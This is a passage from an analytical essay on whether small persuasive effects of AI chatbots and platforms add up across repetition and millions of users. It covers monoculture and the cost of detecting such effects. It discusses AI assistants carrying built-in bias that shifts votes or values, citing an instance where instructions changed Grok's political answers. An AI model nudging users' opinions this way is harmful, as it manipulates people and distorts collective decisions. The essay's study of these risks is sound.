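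Facebook's effects were much smaller than that. If about half of people vote, a 0.39-point gap in turnout corresponds to an r of about 0.004, a thirteenth of the advert's. The largest changes in emotional words had an r of about 0.01. The chatbots in the 2024 American election come closer. Support for Harris differed by 3.1 points between people who talked to her chatbot and people who talked to Trump's, which corresponds to an r of about 0.03.

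Götz, Gosling and Rentfrow (2022) defended small effects more broadly in *Small Effects*. They drew on genetics to argue that complex behaviour has many causes, so any one cause probably has a small effect. A field that demands large effects will therefore publish inflated ones and overlook real small ones. They added that small effects can matter when they accumulate over time or across many people.

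In *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?* (2022), Primbs, Pennington and colleagues replied that anyone who claims that small effects accumulate must show it, or at least say what evidence would prove them wrong. They also warned against reading too much into small average effects in medicine. A bulletproof vest has a large effect on people who get shot, but a tiny effect on a whole country's death rate because most people never need one. In most psychological studies, everyone in the sample could have responded, so a small average may mean that the effect is weak.

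Facebook's voting message is more like the vest. Most people were certain to vote or certain not to, so the message could matter only to the rest. The small average effect could therefore come from a few people whose decision the message changed. The emotion experiment is harder to defend this way, because almost anyone who posts could have written a gloomier post.

In *Not all effects are indispensable*, Anvari, Kievit and colleagues examined 48 works that cited Götz and his co-authors. In 31 of them, researchers used the citation to justify an effect's importance, and none of the 48 considered an argument against it. Anvari and colleagues want researchers to name both what would enlarge an effect outside the laboratory and what would shrink it. Repetition might enlarge it, but people also get used to things, resist them or return to their usual state. Effects can also reverse in a new population.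 Among poorer couples, American marriage programmes based on research with middle-class couples had good results at one site, no effect at six and bad results at another.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Funder and Ozer write that small effects accumulate in "certainly not all" circumstances, and they list habituation among the reasons they may not. The two sides still disagree about who has to supply the evidence, and for AI, the people making the large claim have not yet supplied it.

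### Does repetition add up?

Funder and Ozer's best example of accumulation comes from the psychologist Robert Abelson's study of baseball. A batter's skill correlates at only about 0.06 with the result of one turn at bat. But a typical player has about 550 turns in a season, and by the end the better batter has clearly made more hits. Unlike a hit, which stays on the record, a change of opinion can fade, so the comparison works only if each exposure has some lasting effect.

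The chatbot experiments allow a rough estimate. About 40% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. Suppose someone has one such conversation every month, and the accumulated change always shrinks to 40% before the next. The total then approaches

1 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.7

times the effect of a single conversation, however many years this goes on. But at that rate almost nothing would remain of one conversation after ten months, and the 2026 follow-up still found 1.9 of the original 12.9 points. If each conversation left 1.9 points permanently, twelve of them would leave about 23. The experiments can't decide between these answers, because they measured what one conversation leaves behind. Later conversations would probably add less as the arguments became familiar.

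The consequences can also build up even if the effect itself doesn't. Funder and Ozer describe a woman who comes home from a hated job each evening slightly more likely to snap at her husband. She has recovered by morning, but after two years the extra quarrels may have damaged the marriage. Flattering advice could work similarly. It could make someone less willing to apologize, and even if that lasts only an evening each time, she could lose a friend over the apologies she never made, which would be a serious harm without any change in her values.

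### Ten thousand advisers and one assistant

People have always taken advice from others with opinions, so a shared AI system needs to differ in some way from many separate advisers. Suppose 10,000 advisers have 10,000 clients each, and each adviser shifts the clients' votes by 0.4 percentage points. That is 40 people per adviser and 400,000 in all. If each adviser is equally likely to favour either side, most of these shifts cancel, and the typical net change is

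40 × √10,000 = 4,000 people

If one system advises all 100 million clients and shifts them by 0.4 percentage points in the same direction, the net change is 400,000 people. That is a hundred times as many as with the advisers, although the system influences each person no more strongly than an adviser did.

Real advisers are less independent than this. Doctors read the same journals, and teachers attend the same colleges. If 5,500 of the 10,000 advisers favour one side, the net change is about 40,000 people, and if 7,500 do, it is 200,000. A profession can therefore have half the effect of a single shared system when three-quarters of its members favour the same side, even if nobody planned it.

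An AI system also influences its users less uniformly than the example assumes. If it pushes 60% of them one way and 40% the other, the net change falls from 400,000 to 80,000.

Competition between companies helps less than one might expect. Suppose four companies each serve a quarter of the 100 million, and each is independently and equally likely to favour either side. The chance that they split evenly and their effects cancel is three in eight. The chance that three favour one side and one favours the other is one in two, and the net change is then 200,000. The chance that all four favour the same side is one in eight, and the result is then the same as with a single system.

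Campaigns can also deliberately counter each other. If pro-Harris and pro-Trump chatbots had reached the same number of voters, most of their effects would have cancelled out. But a company that builds a bias into its own assistant has an advantage over a campaign, because nobody argues the other side in the same conversation.

### How alike are the models?

Companies train their models on much of the same text, so rival assistants may not favour sides independently. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) comes closest to measuring how much their preferences overlap. It estimated how strongly each model preferred one opinion over another, across many pairs of opinions. The models tended to prefer the same opinions, and models from the same family, such as two sizes of Google's Gemma 3, agreed more than models from different companies. On this evidence,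 the preferences of rival assistants are partly correlated.

Most other measurements concern writing style and ideas, not opinions. Jiang and colleagues, in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), gave many models open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor involving time, and reported that their answers were strikingly similar, using a score on which identical answers get 1. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that Jiang and colleagues set too low a baseline by comparing these scores with those for answers to unrelated requests, which are typically about 0.11. Two answers to the same request that express different ideas still typically score about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of such pairs score above 0.8, the level Jiang and colleagues treated as a sign of convergence.

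This objection doesn't account for all of the similarity. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas, and when Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors about time, 80% of the answers mentioned a river. They also criticize Jiang and colleagues for collecting no human answers for comparison. According to *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), Wenger and Kenett made that comparison with standard creativity tests and found that models' answers resembled each other much more than people's did. But none of this measures a shared influence on values, because two models that both compare time to a river could still disagree about immigration.

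### What a shared algorithm does to decisions

Research on algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, explains more precisely why independence is valuable. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, study two firms that each hire one candidate, in random order. Each firm can use its own recruiter or an algorithmic ranking available to both. If both use the ranking, the second firm hires the best-ranked candidate still available, even if the ranking is mistaken, whereas a separate recruiter would have judged the remaining candidates independently. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, an algorithm can be accurate enough that each firm prefers it to its own recruiter, yet the two firms together hire worse candidates than if both had used their own recruiters.

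Bommasani and colleagues also worried that a shared algorithm would "institutionalize systemic exclusion" by rejecting the same people everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, quote this warning and reply that the number of jobs limits how many people miss out. If three candidates apply for two jobs, one is left without a job whether or not the firms share a ranking. If the rankings are random, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of being that person either way. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also concludes, from a different model of hiring, that monoculture seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare.

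These reassurances don't apply to influence on users. Firms that rank applicants identically still end up with different employees, because each hire takes someone off the market, but any number of people can adopt the same opinion.

The objection that Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling carries over better. They simulate 1,000 people who each, in turn, choose whichever of two options has the better record so far. If everyone sees the same record, a run of bad luck can make the better option look worse, and then nobody tries it again. Several groups with separate records are less likely to all make this mistake. Similarly, if most people took advice about how to live from one assistant, it might keep recommending what had worked for others, and a better way of living could go untried. But Hedden and Raghavan note that a little randomness in the advice, or enough variety in people's tastes,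 can prevent much of this.

### From votes to values

A small number of votes can matter in an election because a narrow lead wins the whole office. Bush's 537-vote margin in Florida in 2000 gave him the same electoral votes as a landslide there would have. Changes in values aren't counted this way, so if 100 million people each become 0.1 points less willing to apologize on a 100-point scale, the sum is 10 million points, but that number doesn't correspond to anything in the world. The change matters if it leads some people to behave differently, or if a custom collapses once enough people abandon it, and an average doesn't show whether either will happen.

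A change in behaviour might also lead to a change in values later. A voting reminder could decide an election, and the new government could change what schools teach. Someone who signs a petition because a chatbot suggested it might come to think of herself as a campaigner. Each of these later effects needs its own evidence, and its size can't be inferred from the size of the change in behaviour. Facebook's researchers counted votes but didn't measure whether new voters cared more about politics a year later.

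The outcomes closest to values were policy priorities on X and willingness to make up after a quarrel, but neither team checked whether the change outlasted the experiment. Only the chatbot research included such a follow-up, and the 1.9-point change recorded there may reflect new beliefs about the policies rather than new values.

### Why outsiders may not see the effect

If half of people vote, the number needed in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.39 percentage points is

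n = 2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.0039² ≈ 258,000

Here 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome when half of people say yes, 1.96 is the usual threshold for statistical significance, and 0.84 gives the 80% chance. The two groups together need about 516,000 people, nearly seven times as many as took part in the largest chatbot experiment. Paying each person $25, the amount the Facebook deactivation study paid each member of its control group, would cost about $13 million. Detecting an effect of 0.1 points would take 3.9 million people in each group.

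Even well-funded outside researchers can't choose which users get an altered model, and if a company updates everyone within two days, as OpenAI did in April 2025, no untreated group remains. They could compare opinions before and after the update, but a poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, and a news event in the same week could move opinion by more than the update did. The company can avoid these difficulties by giving the new model to a random half of its users first.

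Outsiders can test the assistant itself far more easily. The *New York Times* needed only 41 questions to show that xAI's instructions had changed Grok's political answers. A bias too weak to detect in voters' behaviour may therefore be obvious in the assistant's answers. This check works only if testers get the same answers as ordinary users, which is less certain when an assistant remembers and adapts to each user.

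### How writers have used the early studies

Epstein and colleagues apply the multiplication argument to AI when they estimate that biased answers could shift 2.9 million American votes. That is about 19% of the 15 million voters they count as undecided, close to the net shift they measured after one answer. The estimate therefore avoids the common mistake of treating vote manipulation power, which is a percentage increase in supporters, as a share of all voters. But it assumes that all of these undecided voters see one-sided answers and that neither time nor a rival source undoes the shift.

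Aaron Brown, who reviewed Epstein's work for *Reason*, reported the Facebook effect correctly and used it to argue that Epstein's totals for Google were too high. However, the Facebook effect was on turnout, which is a different outcome from the choice of candidate that Epstein studied.

Anvari and colleagues cite the voting message as an example of a small effect that grew as it spread. In their account, the message changed what users expressed on Facebook, which changed how their close friends voted. The experiment can't show how any influence reached friends, because Facebook randomly chose who saw the message but not who clicked "I Voted". Anvari and colleagues don't mention how uncertain the estimate for friends is, although they ask other researchers to justify claims that small effects grow.
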